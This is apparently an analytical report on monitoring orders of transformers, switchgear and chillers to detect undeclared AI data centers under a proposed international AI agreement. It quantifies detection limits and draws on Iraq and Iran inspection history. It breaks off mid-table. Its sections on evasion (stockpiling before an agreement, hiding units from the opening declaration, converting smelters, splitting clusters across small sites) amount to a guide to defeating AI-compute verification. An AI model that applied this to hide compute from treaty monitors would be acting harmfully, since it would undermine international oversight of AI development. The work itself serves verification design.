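# Evading Procurement Monitoring of AI Data Centers: Stockpiles, Repurposed Sites and Diverted Orders

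## The equipment behind an AI data center and who sees it ordered

Procurement monitoring means watching orders, sales and shipments of equipment for signs of undeclared construction. For AI data centers, this is mostly ordinary power and cooling equipment, such as transformers, switchgear, pumps and chillers. A large cluster of AI chips cannot run without it, so a state that wants to hide a cluster still has to get the equipment from somewhere. Procurement monitoring matters mainly for proposed international agreements to limit AI development, under which each party would want evidence that the others were not hiding data centers.

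Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted the articles of one such agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward AI far more capable than people. The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, the computation that sets a model's parameters. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

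Inspectors can only count operations if they know where the chips are. The draft therefore also requires any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power to be in a declared site, which is a facility whose location and use the party has reported. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Chips count as one set if they share a location, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second join them, or if they work together over a network. Each party has 120 days from the agreement's start to find, register and consolidate its clusters, and must update the register at least every 90 days.

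The number 16 comes from a short calculation. An H100 running at half its peak 8-bit speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Sixteen of them take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, which is slow enough to make cheating at that size unattractive. A cluster of 100,000 takes under three hours to perform 10²⁴ operations.

The draft defines "AI hardware" to include power supplies and cooling equipment as well as chips, but its registration duties apply to the chips. It leaves the list of other "relevant hardware" at chip factories to an annex that nobody has written. Monitoring purchases of transformers and chillers would be an addition to the draft.

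### Why look past the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips than search for data centers, but the chips that already exist are difficult to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million, and the rest belong to small known firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further investigation.

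Even when the owner of the chips is known, the building that houses them may not be. Epoch's catalogue of large facilities covers only 15% of the chips. Similarly, the dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10–20% of AI supercomputers, partly because companies often choose not to report them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also cites an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in a single year. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China in total.

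Most of those chips probably sit in ordinary commercial server rooms, so a million untraced chips is an upper limit on what a state could hide and gives little evidence of how many any state is hiding. Still, even the low end of the smuggling estimate would fill a very large cluster, and controls on new chip production can't affect chips that left the factory years ago. Those chips still need electricity and cooling, which is the argument for monitoring power and cooling equipment too.

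Sources disagree about how much a monitor would learn that way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists information from data center suppliers among 15 supplementary checks, a category for methods that look very limited in scope or that a violator could clearly get around. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calls financial and procurement intelligence "very well-suited" to uncovering training spread over many sites, because such training is expensive. It estimates that training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, a large Meta model from 2024, while evading the MIRI draft's limits would cost roughly $441 million, and that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost several billion dollars.

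The two judgments are more compatible than they seem. Spending on that scale does leave evidence, but much of the money goes to chips, and the total does not show that an analyst could pick a dozen suspicious transformers out of a national market. Baker and colleagues also grant that even a weak check can be useful, because the effort of evading it may expose the violator to a stronger one. They give the example of a data center on the seabed, which would be hidden from satellites, but whose builder would probably have to hire one of the few companies that know how to do the work. That company's employees might then reveal the project.

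There is little about this question in the proposals themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight of them into categories. These include chip registries, factory inspections, satellite surveillance, power monitoring and financial intelligence, but there is no category for orders of electrical and cooling equipment.

### From the grid to the rack

Electricity reaches a large site at high voltage because, for a given power, a higher voltage means a smaller current and thinner conductors. In a three-phase system, the current is roughly the power divided by the product of √3 and the voltage. Carrying 120 megawatts (MW) takes about 5,000 amperes at 13,800 volts, but about 144,000 amperes at 480 volts, a level that building equipment can use. Designers therefore lower the voltage in steps and leave the last steps until the power is close to the computers.

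The first step happens at a substation. Small sites draw on one that the utility already runs for the neighbourhood, while large data centers, as Pilz and Heim (2023) note in *Compute at Scale*, have entire substations of their own. The main machine there is the power transformer, a large unit that steps grid voltage down and that a factory usually builds to the customer's specification. (Its lead time, the wait from order to delivery, is long enough to matter a good deal to an evader's planning.)

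Power leaves the substation at medium voltage, which *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) defines as anything above 1,000 volts of alternating current. It passes through medium-voltage switchgear, the breakers and switches that route the current and cut off a faulty circuit before the fault spreads. Manufacturers ship switchgear as rows of steel cabinets called line-ups. Distribution transformers then lower the voltage to what the building uses. They are smaller, standard units, and any new factory, hospital or apartment block is likely to need one.

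Backup power equipment sits between the distribution transformers and the computers. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) holds batteries that take over the instant the grid fails, and diesel generators then start up. Current flows from the UPS through a power distribution unit to a busway, a long enclosed conductor that runs above the rows of racks. Power supplies in each rack convert it to direct current, typically at about 48 volts, for the servers.

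AI sites have changed most in their racks. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) puts an ordinary rack at 10–30 kilowatts (kW) and reports that 48-volt distribution becomes problematic above about 120 kW. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes AI racks that approach or exceed 100 kW. The problem is again the current, since a 120 kW rack needs 2,500 amperes at 48 volts but only 150 at 800 volts. To reduce the current, Nvidia introduced an 800-volt direct-current design in 2025. The design also removes some conversion stages, which can raise efficiency by up to 5%.

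The new design changes which goods a monitor should watch. An 800-volt site can keep a conventional transformer and add a rectifier, or it can use a solid-state transformer, a cabinet of power electronics that turns medium-voltage alternating current straight into direct current. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* predicts that the industry will move from bulky conventional transformers to solid-state ones. If that happens, a watchlist that names only conventional transformers would miss some orders. But as long as solid-state transformers are new and have few buyers, an order for a hundred of them should be easier to interpret than an order for a hundred conventional ones.

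### From the rack to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity that enters the racks becomes heat, so the cooling plant needs almost as much capacity as the computers draw in power. Some H100 servers use air cooling. Fans blow air across the chips, and coils remove the heat from the room. Some newer AI chips require liquid cooling, in which coolant runs through metal plates on top of the chips and a coolant distribution unit transfers the heat to the building's separate water loop.

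A chiller, in effect a very large refrigerator, cools the building's water and pushes the heat into outdoor equipment. The type of outdoor equipment depends on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten find that at around 10 MW operators use cooling towers, which shed heat by evaporating water, or large water-cooled chiller plants. This equipment only pays for itself above 5 to 10 MW. Near 1 MW, vendors' reference designs use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes that sit on a roof or a concrete pad. Each has a capacity of a few hundred tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW of heat). Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets buy the same chillers.

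Evaporative cooling uses a lot of water. Baker and colleagues cite a figure from Pilz and Heim of 1,800 to 2,900 litres per megawatt per hour. At that rate, a 120 MW site would use 5 to 8 million litres a day, and its water supplier would know about it. Sites that rely on chillers without evaporation avoid this water use but need more electricity.

### A cluster of 100,000 H100s

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes. That is 1.2 kW per chip, so 100,000 H100s would need about 120 MW. The 100,000 chips alone would cost around $3 billion at the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16.

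The 120 MW figure is approximate. Each H100 draws 700 watts, and the rest of the power goes to other processors, memory, networking, cooling and electrical losses. Koopmanschap and Barten allow 1 kW of heat per H100, which suggests an IT load (the power drawn by the computers alone) of about 100 MW, leaving 20 MW for everything else. That split combines two estimates, so it could easily be off by 10 MW in either direction.

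The table lists the equipment needed for 120 MW. Transformer capacity is measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are close enough to megawatts for this purpose. Except for the rack figures and the approximate size of an air-cooled chiller, the unit sizes are assumed round numbers, because designers choose among many ratings. Halving a unit's rating doubles the number of units needed.

| Item | Unit size | Units for 120 MW | Custom or catalogue | Who learns of the order |
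|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformer | 80 MVA (assumed) | 2, plus 1 spare | Usually custom | Maker, heavy-haul shipper, utility, installer; customs if imported |
| Medium-voltage switchgear line-up | 2,000 A at 13.8 kV, about 48 MVA (assumed) | 3, or 6 with a duplicate feed | Standard cabinets, configured to order | Maker, installer, often the utility; customs if imported |
| Distribution transformer | 2.5 MVA (assumed) | 48, or 96 with a duplicate feed | Catalogue | Maker or distributor, installer; customs if imported |
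| UPS | 1 MW (assumed) | About 100, for the computers only | Catalogue | Maker or distributor, installer; customs if imported |
| Backup generator | 3 MW (assumed) | 40 | Catalogue | Maker or dealer, installer, fuel supplier; customs if imported |
| Rack | 10–30 kW; about 120 kW for new AI racks | 3,300–10,000; about 830 | Catalogue; new AI racks come with the chips | Server maker, shipper; customs if imported |
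| Coolant distribution unit | 1 MW (assumed) | About 100, if liquid cools every rack | Catalogue | Maker, installer; customs if imported |
| Air-cooled chiller | 300 tons, about 1.05 MW of heat | About 95 | Catalogue | Maker or distributor, installer; customs if imported |
| Water-cooled chiller, with cooling towers (the alternative) | 2,000 tons, about 7 MW of heat (assumed) | About 15 | Configured to order | Maker, installer, water supplier; customs if imported |

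Some sellers learn more than others about where their equipment goes. A manufacturer designing a power transformer needs to know the grid voltage and the electrical conditions at the substation, so it deals with the project's engineers and generally finds out where the unit is going. A standard chiller may pass through a distributor's warehouse, and its manufacturer may never learn who uses it. Orders for three custom transformers with known destinations could therefore be more useful to a monitor than orders for ninety-five chillers with unknown ones.

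The people who know about an order may not be willing to report it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways for outsiders to learn of purchases without the buyer's cooperation. Customs records show goods that cross a border, and financial intelligence picks up large or unusual payments. The paper's examples are graphics processors and unspecified "critical components", but purchases of equipment with more ordinary uses are harder to interpret. A sudden surge in imports of AI chips has few innocent explanations, whereas a surge in transformers may just mean that a country is building housing. And if a state makes its own transformers, owns its own utility and pays through its own banks, everyone in the right-hand column of the table may answer to the government under suspicion, so imported equipment is much more useful to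 a foreign monitor.

Monitors who can see an order clearly still can't tell from it whether the equipment is for AI. Scher and Thiergart estimate that more than 80% of data center electricity goes to non-AI uses, and the transformers and chillers that serve a bank's servers look the same as those that serve an AI cluster. An order sized for 120 MW could also be for heavy industry. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need comparable amounts of power, to check that nobody has secretly converted one into an AI data center.

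The size of the data center matters just as much. Sixteen H100s, the MIRI draft's limit, draw about 19 kW, which fits within one ordinary rack and requires no new transformer, so procurement monitoring can't help detect a violation of that size. By Koopmanschap and Barten's account, cooling equipment only starts to look unusual somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents. The running example of 100,000 is well above that range.

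The power needed for a given amount of computing will fall if chips keep improving. Scher and Thiergart cite a rise in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. If a whole site follows that trend, 100,000 H100-equivalents need 75 MW with chips one year newer than the H100, about 47 MW with chips two years newer and about 29 MW with chips three years newer. Better training methods also reduce the power needed. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Together, these rates would shrink the electrical plant needed for a given ability almost fivefold a year. An agreement that restricted AI research, as the MIRI draft does, would aim to slow the improvement in training methods, but it could do nothing about efficient chips already in circulation.

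### Four traces, and four things an evader can do to them

A data center's signature is the set of four traces it leaves when someone orders, ships, installs and runs its equipment.

- The order: a contract, a deposit, a specification and a slot in a factory's schedule. For the running example that means contracts for three power transformers and dozens of distribution transformers, probably with several suppliers.
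- The delivery: shipping papers, insurance and customs entries, and in the case of a power transformer a slow, conspicuous trip by ship, rail or special trailer.
- The construction: a substation, a cooling yard, building permits, and crews of electricians and refrigeration technicians who remember where they worked.
- The operation: electricity use, waste heat and sometimes water use, for as long as the chips run.

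Procurement monitoring in the strict sense covers the ordering and delivery of equipment. Satellite images, power records and inspections cover construction and operation. Tracking orders is especially useful because they come first, so it can warn a monitor before any chips are running and narrow down where satellites should look.

An evader can try to hide a purchase of transformers by making it before the agreement starts and before the period for which parties must hand over purchase records. The paperwork still exists, but no party has to produce it. The evader can also take over a site that already has a substation, so that nobody has to order one.

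Disguise, by contrast, leaves the order in plain view but makes it look like lawful trade, so the monitor sees every transaction and draws the wrong conclusion. A declared data center might order more capacity than its stated work requires, or units bought by a declared project might end up at another address.

The remaining option is to split the purchase into orders too small to attract notice. Scher and Thiergart imagine 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites of 5,000 chips, which train one model together over a network. At 6 MW, each site needs three 2.5 MVA distribution transformers and about five air-cooled chillers, and may be able to draw power from the utility's existing lines without its own power transformer. Splitting does not reduce the total purchase, which with rounding comes to 60 distribution transformers, compared with 48 for the single large site (excluding duplicates). But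 each order looks no larger than one for a mid-sized office or a small factory.

Each of these moves hides some traces but not others. Buying equipment early does not conceal the construction site. A converted smelter needs no new substation, but it does need cooling equipment that a smelter never had, which must be bought from a supplier. Splitting the cluster across 20 sites makes each site's electricity use unremarkable, but it means many more installers know about a site. The total draw stays close to 120 MW in every case, so a monitor who missed the orders can still look for it on the grid, unless it is spread among thousands of ordinary customers.

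## How a monitor turns orders into evidence

A single order for transformers proves very little, so a monitor has to compare orders with something. The simplest comparison uses national totals. The monitor adds up everything that entered the country's stock of equipment and subtracts everything that someone can account for. This is a material balance, and nuclear inspectors have long used the same arithmetic to look for missing uranium and plutonium. For one type of equipment over one year:

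*unexplained units = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements − units seen installed*

The opening stock is every unit in the country at the start of the year, in use or in storage. The last term is every unit the monitor can locate at the end, including declared spares. Suppose a country starts with 5,000 power transformers, builds 300, imports 500, exports 50 and scraps 150. It should then have 5,600. If the monitor can find only 5,597, three are missing, enough for the 120 MW cluster of 100,000 H100s.

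This would be an excellent test if the six figures were exact, but all of them contain errors, some enormous.

### Where the six figures come from

The opening stock is probably the least certain figure. *The Trouble with Transformers*, by roblh, reports that the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a government laboratory, estimated in 2024 that the United States had 60–80 million distribution transformers and between 4,900 and 6,799 large power transformers. Even for the large units, the low and high estimates differ by about 1,900, far more than the three the monitor is looking for.

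A monitor can avoid this problem by ignoring equipment already in service and comparing only the year's new deliveries with the year's new installations. But this comparison also leaves out equipment that a state bought earlier and stored in a warehouse. A baseline declaration, the inventory that each party reports when the agreement starts, would add that equipment back to the count, provided the party is honest or inspectors can enter the warehouses.

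Production figures have to come from factories. Yao and Dvorkin (2026), in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, built something close to a public material balance for American grid equipment. In their model, the stocks of transformers, inverters and backup power systems grow as the country adds load and shrink as old units fail. Yao and Dvorkin could not model the factories directly because data on output and assembly capacity are often proprietary or missing, so they estimated how much equipment could be made from the available copper, steel and other materials.

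They find that if demand grows quickly, the United States will be 28.5% short of the equipment it needs in 2030. That figure ranges from 21.4% to 36.7%, a difference of about 145 gigavolt-amperes (GVA, or thousands of MVA), depending on how much of the wider electrical-machinery industry's material goes into this equipment. All the power and distribution transformers in the 120 MW example total 0.36 GVA, roughly 400 times less than that difference. A monitor with access to factory records would do much better than a forecast built on copper statistics, but it would start from a poor public record.

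A monitor can use materials to check whether a factory is lying about its output. Large power transformers depend on a special grain-oriented steel that only one American mill produces, as Tuddenham (2026) notes in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*. Comparing the mill's deliveries with the factories' declared output might expose an undeclared production line. It wouldn't expose the example's three transformers, which contain about 300 tons of steel by Yao and Dvorkin's coefficients, because American grid equipment used about 486,000 tons of steel in 2024.

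Customs figures for imports and exports are less reliable than they look. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which lobbies for domestic manufacturers, puts American transformer imports in 2025 at $30 billion in one place and $35.4 billion in another. The larger figure is for a tariff heading that also includes power converters, such as ordinary chargers. Dollar totals also don't measure how many units arrived.

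Unit counts can also be hard to compare across sources. According to Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that American imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025. That is more than the laboratory's estimate of the entire national stock of large power transformers. The two counts must be based on different definitions of a large transformer, so combining them in one balance would give a meaningless result.

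Goods can also be relabelled in a third country on the way. The Coalition for a Prosperous America reports that Chinese transformer exports to Vietnam grew by $1.5 billion between 2020 and 2025, while American imports from Vietnam grew by nearly the same amount. It suspects that Chinese goods are passing through Vietnam to avoid tariffs. The match could be a coincidence, so it is weak evidence on its own. The group's switchgear figures are much more convincing. China sold Mexico $0.46 billion of switchgear while Mexico sold the United States $41.5 billion, so relabelled Chinese goods could make up only a small share. Rerouting would not distort a national balance, because a transformer that comes through Vietnam still counts as one import, but it would send a monitor who wants the manufacturer's records to the wrong country.

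Yao and Dvorkin estimate retirements with survival curves, which give the fraction of units likely to have failed by each age. Shortening the assumed lifetimes lowers their estimate of the 2030 transformer shortfall from 14.5% to 12.6%. A harder problem is that retired units can return to service. The Coalition for a Prosperous America reports that Crusoe, which is building a 1.2 GW campus for OpenAI in Texas, has refurbished transformers from closed power plants. A monitor should therefore subtract a retired unit only when someone can show that it was scrapped.

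A monitor needs a complete list of sites to count installed units. American analysts can't agree on that list even for their own country.

### How much error hides 120 megawatts

Suppose a country adds 10 GW of data centers a year, and assume for now that the monitor can identify the equipment meant for them. If the balance has a typical error of 3%, the error is 300 MW, more than twice the hidden 120 MW.

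How much this matters depends on where the monitor sets its alarm level. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 300 MW, and the monitor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in any year when the state is honest. The alarm level is then 1.645 standard deviations, or about 493 MW. A state hiding 120 MW would set off the alarm only if random error added at least another 373 MW in the same direction, which happens about 11% of the time. Since an honest state would set it off 5% of the time, an alarm is only weak evidence that a state is hiding something.

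The same calculation gives the accuracy that a monitor would need:

| Typical error | In megawatts | Chance of catching a hidden 120 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | 11% |
| 1% | 100 | 33% |
| 0.73% | 73 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 77% |
| 0.36% | 36 | 95% |

For a 95% chance, the error must fall to about an eighth of its original size. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so each of the six figures would have to be right to within about 15 MW. Waiting for more data doesn't help, because the hidden 120 MW stays the same size while each further year adds more error. After four years, the typical error of the running total has doubled to 600 MW.

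It was also generous to assume that the monitor knows which equipment is for data centers. Somebody building a secret cluster is unlikely to disclose that when ordering, so the balance has to include every transformer in the country. In Yao and Dvorkin's high-growth case, the United States adds 631.5 GVA of new transformers in 2030. The 0.36 GVA in the example is less than 0.06% of that, and national statistics are unlikely to be that accurate.

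A balance can still limit how much a state could be hiding. At 3% error on 10 GW, the monitor has a 95% chance of noticing about 990 MW of hidden capacity, enough to power about 820,000 H100s. That limit would be useful, but a state could still hide a lot of capacity below it with less chance of being noticed.

### Matching orders to sites

Totals leave out most of the information in the records. An order normally lists a buyer, a rating and a delivery address, and a power transformer has a serial number on its nameplate. A monitor can therefore try to match each order to a site. If the records leave the match uncertain, the monitor can settle it with an end-use check, which is a visit or a further record check to confirm that the goods are where the buyer said they would be.

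The country adding 10 GW needs about 250 power transformers a year, at three per 120 MW. A 3% error in that total is seven or eight units, which is enough to hide three extra ones. If the monitor tracks individual orders instead, and 3% of them fail to match any site because of typing errors, late paperwork or a change of plan, it has a list of about eight legitimate units and the three extra ones. It can visit the addresses, at most eleven, and remove the legitimate units from the list. An error in a total can't be checked this way because it isn't tied to any particular transformer.

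When a monitor relies on totals, the smallest cluster it can detect grows with the market. Matching takes more work as the market grows, but the monitor can hire more inspectors to do it.

Matching works only if the order is in the records. If a state-owned factory builds three transformers and leaves them out of its books, the monitor has no order to match and has to rely on totals, perhaps by comparing the factory's steel purchases with its declared output. A recorded order for a covert site can also be matched to the wrong place if the buyer names a lawful site that could plausibly use the equipment.

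A commercial version of order matching already exists. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, describe the database that their research firm, SemiAnalysis, sells to investors. It covers more than 550 suppliers of data center equipment and over 6,000 of their facilities, and it links each major supplier to individual projects. The firm has no power to demand documents, but it works mostly in an open market where companies want investors to know about their sales. A closed economy would be much harder to track.

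### The market in 2026

Any monitoring method needs a baseline for normal buying, and in 2026 that baseline changes from quarter to quarter. Hubbell, an American maker of electrical equipment, reported in October that its sales to data centers had risen more than 80% in a year. *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025* (Penrod, 2026) takes the figure from Hubbell's earnings call, so it covers one supplier's growth, although the headline implies the whole market's. Even so, a monitor that used last year's sales as its baseline would find a suspicious surge at nearly every large buyer.

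Shortages make evasion harder to spot, because buyers who fear running out do things that would otherwise look suspicious. Hidden buyers and unusual routes become part of ordinary trade. Crusoe buys equipment before its customers have confirmed their orders, according to Infocom, a Greek technology site. At first, a monitor has no final customer to check those orders against. Crusoe has also started making its own switchgear, so that equipment has no outside seller. Knuhtsen and colleagues add that several American companies now act as brokers for Chinese manufacturers, and that few buyers will admit to using Chinese equipment.

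Long order queues also help the monitor. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that big manufacturers such as Hitachi Energy and GE Vernova have sold their main lines three to four years ahead, and that buyers pay in advance to hold a place in the queue. A few companies therefore have long lists of customers who have already put money down. If Yao and Dvorkin are right, the lists will stay long. They project a 14.5% transformer shortfall in 2030, which grows to 25% if trade disruption cuts material supplies from less predictable countries by 70%.

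Announced projects are a far worse guide than orders. Techstrong.it reports that some developers submit the same data center to several utilities and build wherever they get the best terms. By April 2026, the Texas grid operator had requests to connect more than 410 GW of large loads, though the state's peak demand has never exceeded about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues class 311 GW of this as phantom data centers. Developers buy transformers for few of these phantom projects, because sellers want a deposit. A monitor should therefore start from the orders and look for equipment that can't be matched to a project. If it started from the announcements, it would find hundreds of projects without equipment, nearly all of them harmless.

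Unreliable announcements have also led to a public argument about how many data centers are late. Sightline Climate (2026), a market-intelligence company, counted at least 16 GW of large data centers due worldwide in 2026, with only about 5 GW under construction. It predicted that 30–50% would not be ready that year. In the United States, it counted 12 GW due, with about a third under construction. By April, several news outlets were reporting that half of the American projects faced delay or cancellation.

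Knuhtsen and colleagues call this badly wrong, arguing that Sightline took speculative announcements at face value and missed much of the real construction. By their count, the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. Their forecast for the big cloud companies' North American sites had moved by about 1% in six months. A companion piece, *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), puts US additions in 2026 at 21 GW. By contrast, Sightline's total for the whole world in 2025 was just under 6 GW, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

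A third count, by the investment bank Jefferies, found 24 GW scheduled in the United States for 2026, with 12 GW of it under construction, according to The Register. The construction figure is well above Sightline's, which supports SemiAnalysis on the main point, but the count also supports Sightline's broader claim that many projects are late. Both Sightline and SemiAnalysis sell data and have a reason to criticize rivals. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, since Sightline counts only sites above 50 MW.

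For a monitor, the size of the disagreement matters more than which tracker is right. Professional trackers' estimates of a single year's additions in one of the world's most open markets differ by at least 9 GW, equivalent to 75 clusters of 120 MW. An agreement that required parties to declare their sites would give inspectors a list that none of these companies has. Without that list, the number of units seen installed would be close to guesswork.

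### Iraq's growth medium and aluminium tubes

Inspectors have done this before with other goods. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to check that Iraq had given up its biological weapons, which Iraq denied ever having made. UNSCOM looked at Iraq's imports of bacterial growth medium, a nutrient powder that laboratories use to grow cultures. Hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes in 1988 alone, while UNSCOM estimated that its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year.

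This was nearly 200 years' supply of a product that keeps for only a few years. Much of it had also come in large drums, whereas hospital laboratories buy small packs. UNSCOM reported the discrepancy to the Security Council in April 1995. On 1 July Iraq admitted to an offensive biological programme. In August, after the defection of Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons industries, it also admitted filling weapons.

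The balance worked because the hospitals' consumption was such a small share of the total that even a 300% error in it would have made no difference. UNSCOM could also get records from sellers outside Iraq, which Iraq could not edit. With transformers, lawful use is much larger than hidden use. If a country is adding 10 GW a year, its lawful data centers need 83 times as much transformer capacity as the hidden cluster.

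Iraq never accounted for all of the growth medium, and in early 2003 UN inspectors still listed it among their unresolved questions. The US government treated the missing material as a sign that Iraq might still have large amounts of anthrax. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, found no stockpile. Bad records and undocumented destruction probably explain some of the missing medium. Monitors can have good reason to ask about goods that are unaccounted for, but they can't conclude from the gap alone where the goods are, or that they still exist.

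A monitor can know about an order and still misjudge its purpose. In 2001, American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy some 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts concluded that they were for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed, because the walls were too thick for a good centrifuge and the dimensions fitted an artillery rocket that Iraq already made. A National Intelligence Estimate in October 2002 adopted the CIA's view. In March 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges, and in 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee concluded that they were for rockets.

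The procurement intelligence in this case was good, since the analysts knew the alloy, size, quantity and buyer. Iraq's secrecy looked incriminating, but UN sanctions prohibited the purchase for rockets too, so Iraq had reason to hide it either way. A covert order for 120 MW of switchgear could similarly turn out to be for an air base or a sanctioned smelter. To tell the difference, a monitor would need permission to visit the site and engineers who know the equipment's other uses as well as its use in data centers.

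### Iran's procurement channel

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to avoid arguments about purpose by requiring permission in advance. A state that wanted to sell Iran goods on the international lists of nuclear and nuclear-related equipment had to send a proposal to the UN Security Council. A working group of the deal's participants, including Iran, then reviewed it. The seller also had to secure the right to verify how Iran used the goods.

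With such a channel, a listed item that arrives without approval is a violation whatever it is for. Inspectors don't have to estimate Iran's normal consumption or show that anyone meant to enrich uranium with the item.

The channel operated but handled little trade. By the end of 2018 it had received about 40 proposals and approved roughly two thirds. The UN Secretary-General also reported cases in which suppliers had sent, or tried to send, listed goods without going through it. The United States left the deal in 2018, which made companies even more reluctant to sell to Iran. The arrangement ended in September 2025, when UN sanctions returned. A few dozen proposals over three years show little about how well the channel would have caught a determined cheat.

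They also give little detail on how it would handle the volume of orders. American buyers imported more than 8,000 high-power transformers from China alone in ten months. A channel for electrical equipment would have to either be limited to the largest units or approve most orders automatically, with people reviewing only the unusual ones.

### Supplier records in verification proposals

People who write about verifying AI agreements expect supplier information to help, but few expect it to do much more. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues give it two sentences, suggesting that suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal hidden data centers. They rank it as supplementary but don't say whether that is because it is too limited or too easy to evade. Both reasons seem to apply, since a transformer order doesn't show what the chips will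 compute, and a state can buy from its own factories.

Baker and colleagues do rank whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their six main layers of verification, and they list supplier staff among those who could report some violations. They also class financial audits as supplementary, and note that the documents are harder to forge when employees have a safe way to report it. A manufacturer's order book may therefore be most useful as a basis for questioning its sales engineers.

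Another proposal is to copy the checks that banks use against money laundering. A bank has to establish who really owns an account, compare the payments with the customer's stated business and report those that don't fit. A government office collects the reports from all the banks and looks for connections that no single bank could see. For data centers, a similar office would combine equipment sales with company registers, customs data, building permits, grid-connection requests and job advertisements. Each record could be innocent alone, but a new company that leases a warehouse, applies for a 6 MW grid connection and buys five chillers would justify a phone call.

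The proposal, which would start from public records, is still a rough outline, and nobody has measured how well it would perform. Banks report because their own government requires it. Such a requirement wouldn't help if that government were hiding the data center, so the scheme would work best in exporting countries.

The number of false alarms would determine which goods the monitor could cover. If the screening flags 1% of innocent orders and each transformer counts as one order, 8,000 high-power transformers would produce 80 false leads alongside the three real ones, and a small office could check them all. The United States has 60–80 million distribution transformers. If each lasts about 40 years, the country replaces 1.5 to 2 million a year, and the same screening would produce 15,000 to 20,000 false leads, too many for a small office to check.

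## Buying and storing equipment before an agreement takes effect

A state could buy transformers and chillers before a monitor's records begin and keep them in a warehouse, leaving it nothing to order afterwards. This is plausible, since companies have stockpiled chips and chipmaking tools ahead of export controls.

Equipment bought early can also stay hidden from the national balance indefinitely if the state leaves it out of its opening declaration. Suppose a country has 5,003 power transformers when the agreement starts but declares only 5,000, leaving out three in a warehouse. Over the next year it adds a net 600, after exports and scrapping. The monitor expects to find 5,600 and does, because the three hidden units are missing from both the expected total and the count. The two figures will keep matching every year, even after the state installs the three units at a covert site. Better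 data on production and imports wouldn't help. The monitor has to find the error in the opening stock or find the transformers themselves.

### Lead times and treaty timetables

How much equipment a state can buy before an agreement takes effect depends on how long the talks last and how long manufacturers take to deliver. The time from first talks to entry into force varies a lot between treaties. American and Russian negotiators opened formal talks on New START, a nuclear arms treaty, in May 2009, and it entered into force about 90 weeks later, in February 2011. The original START treaty took far longer. Scher and colleagues count nine years of intermittent negotiation before it was signed in 1991, and it took effect only in 1994.

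Lead times for power transformers depend heavily on unit size. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* gives an average of 128 weeks, nearly two and a half years, for the second quarter of 2025. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives 2026 lead times of over 12 months for most units and over 24 months for the largest. Fayyaz (2026), in *24+ Month Lead Times*, reports 36 to 48 months for some specialized units. The 120 MW cluster needs 80 MVA transformers, which are far from the largest, so they could well arrive in less than the 128-week average.

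For most other equipment, Linesight's *Supply chain* (2026) has the most useful recent figures. The construction consultancy gives lead times in the Americas of 26–40 weeks for cooling equipment, from the low 30s to 40 weeks for most switchgear and UPS units, and 100–105 weeks for large generators. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* gives a longer lead time for medium-voltage switchgear, which it says can take 80 weeks in North America. It also gives up to 50 weeks for transformers, presumably the smaller kinds. Giga Energy, a vendor, quotes a roughly similar 40-plus weeks for the distribution transformers that data centers use.

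The table sets these figures against a 90-week timetable like New START's.

| Equipment | Lead time in weeks | Latest order date for delivery by entry into force |
|---|---|---|
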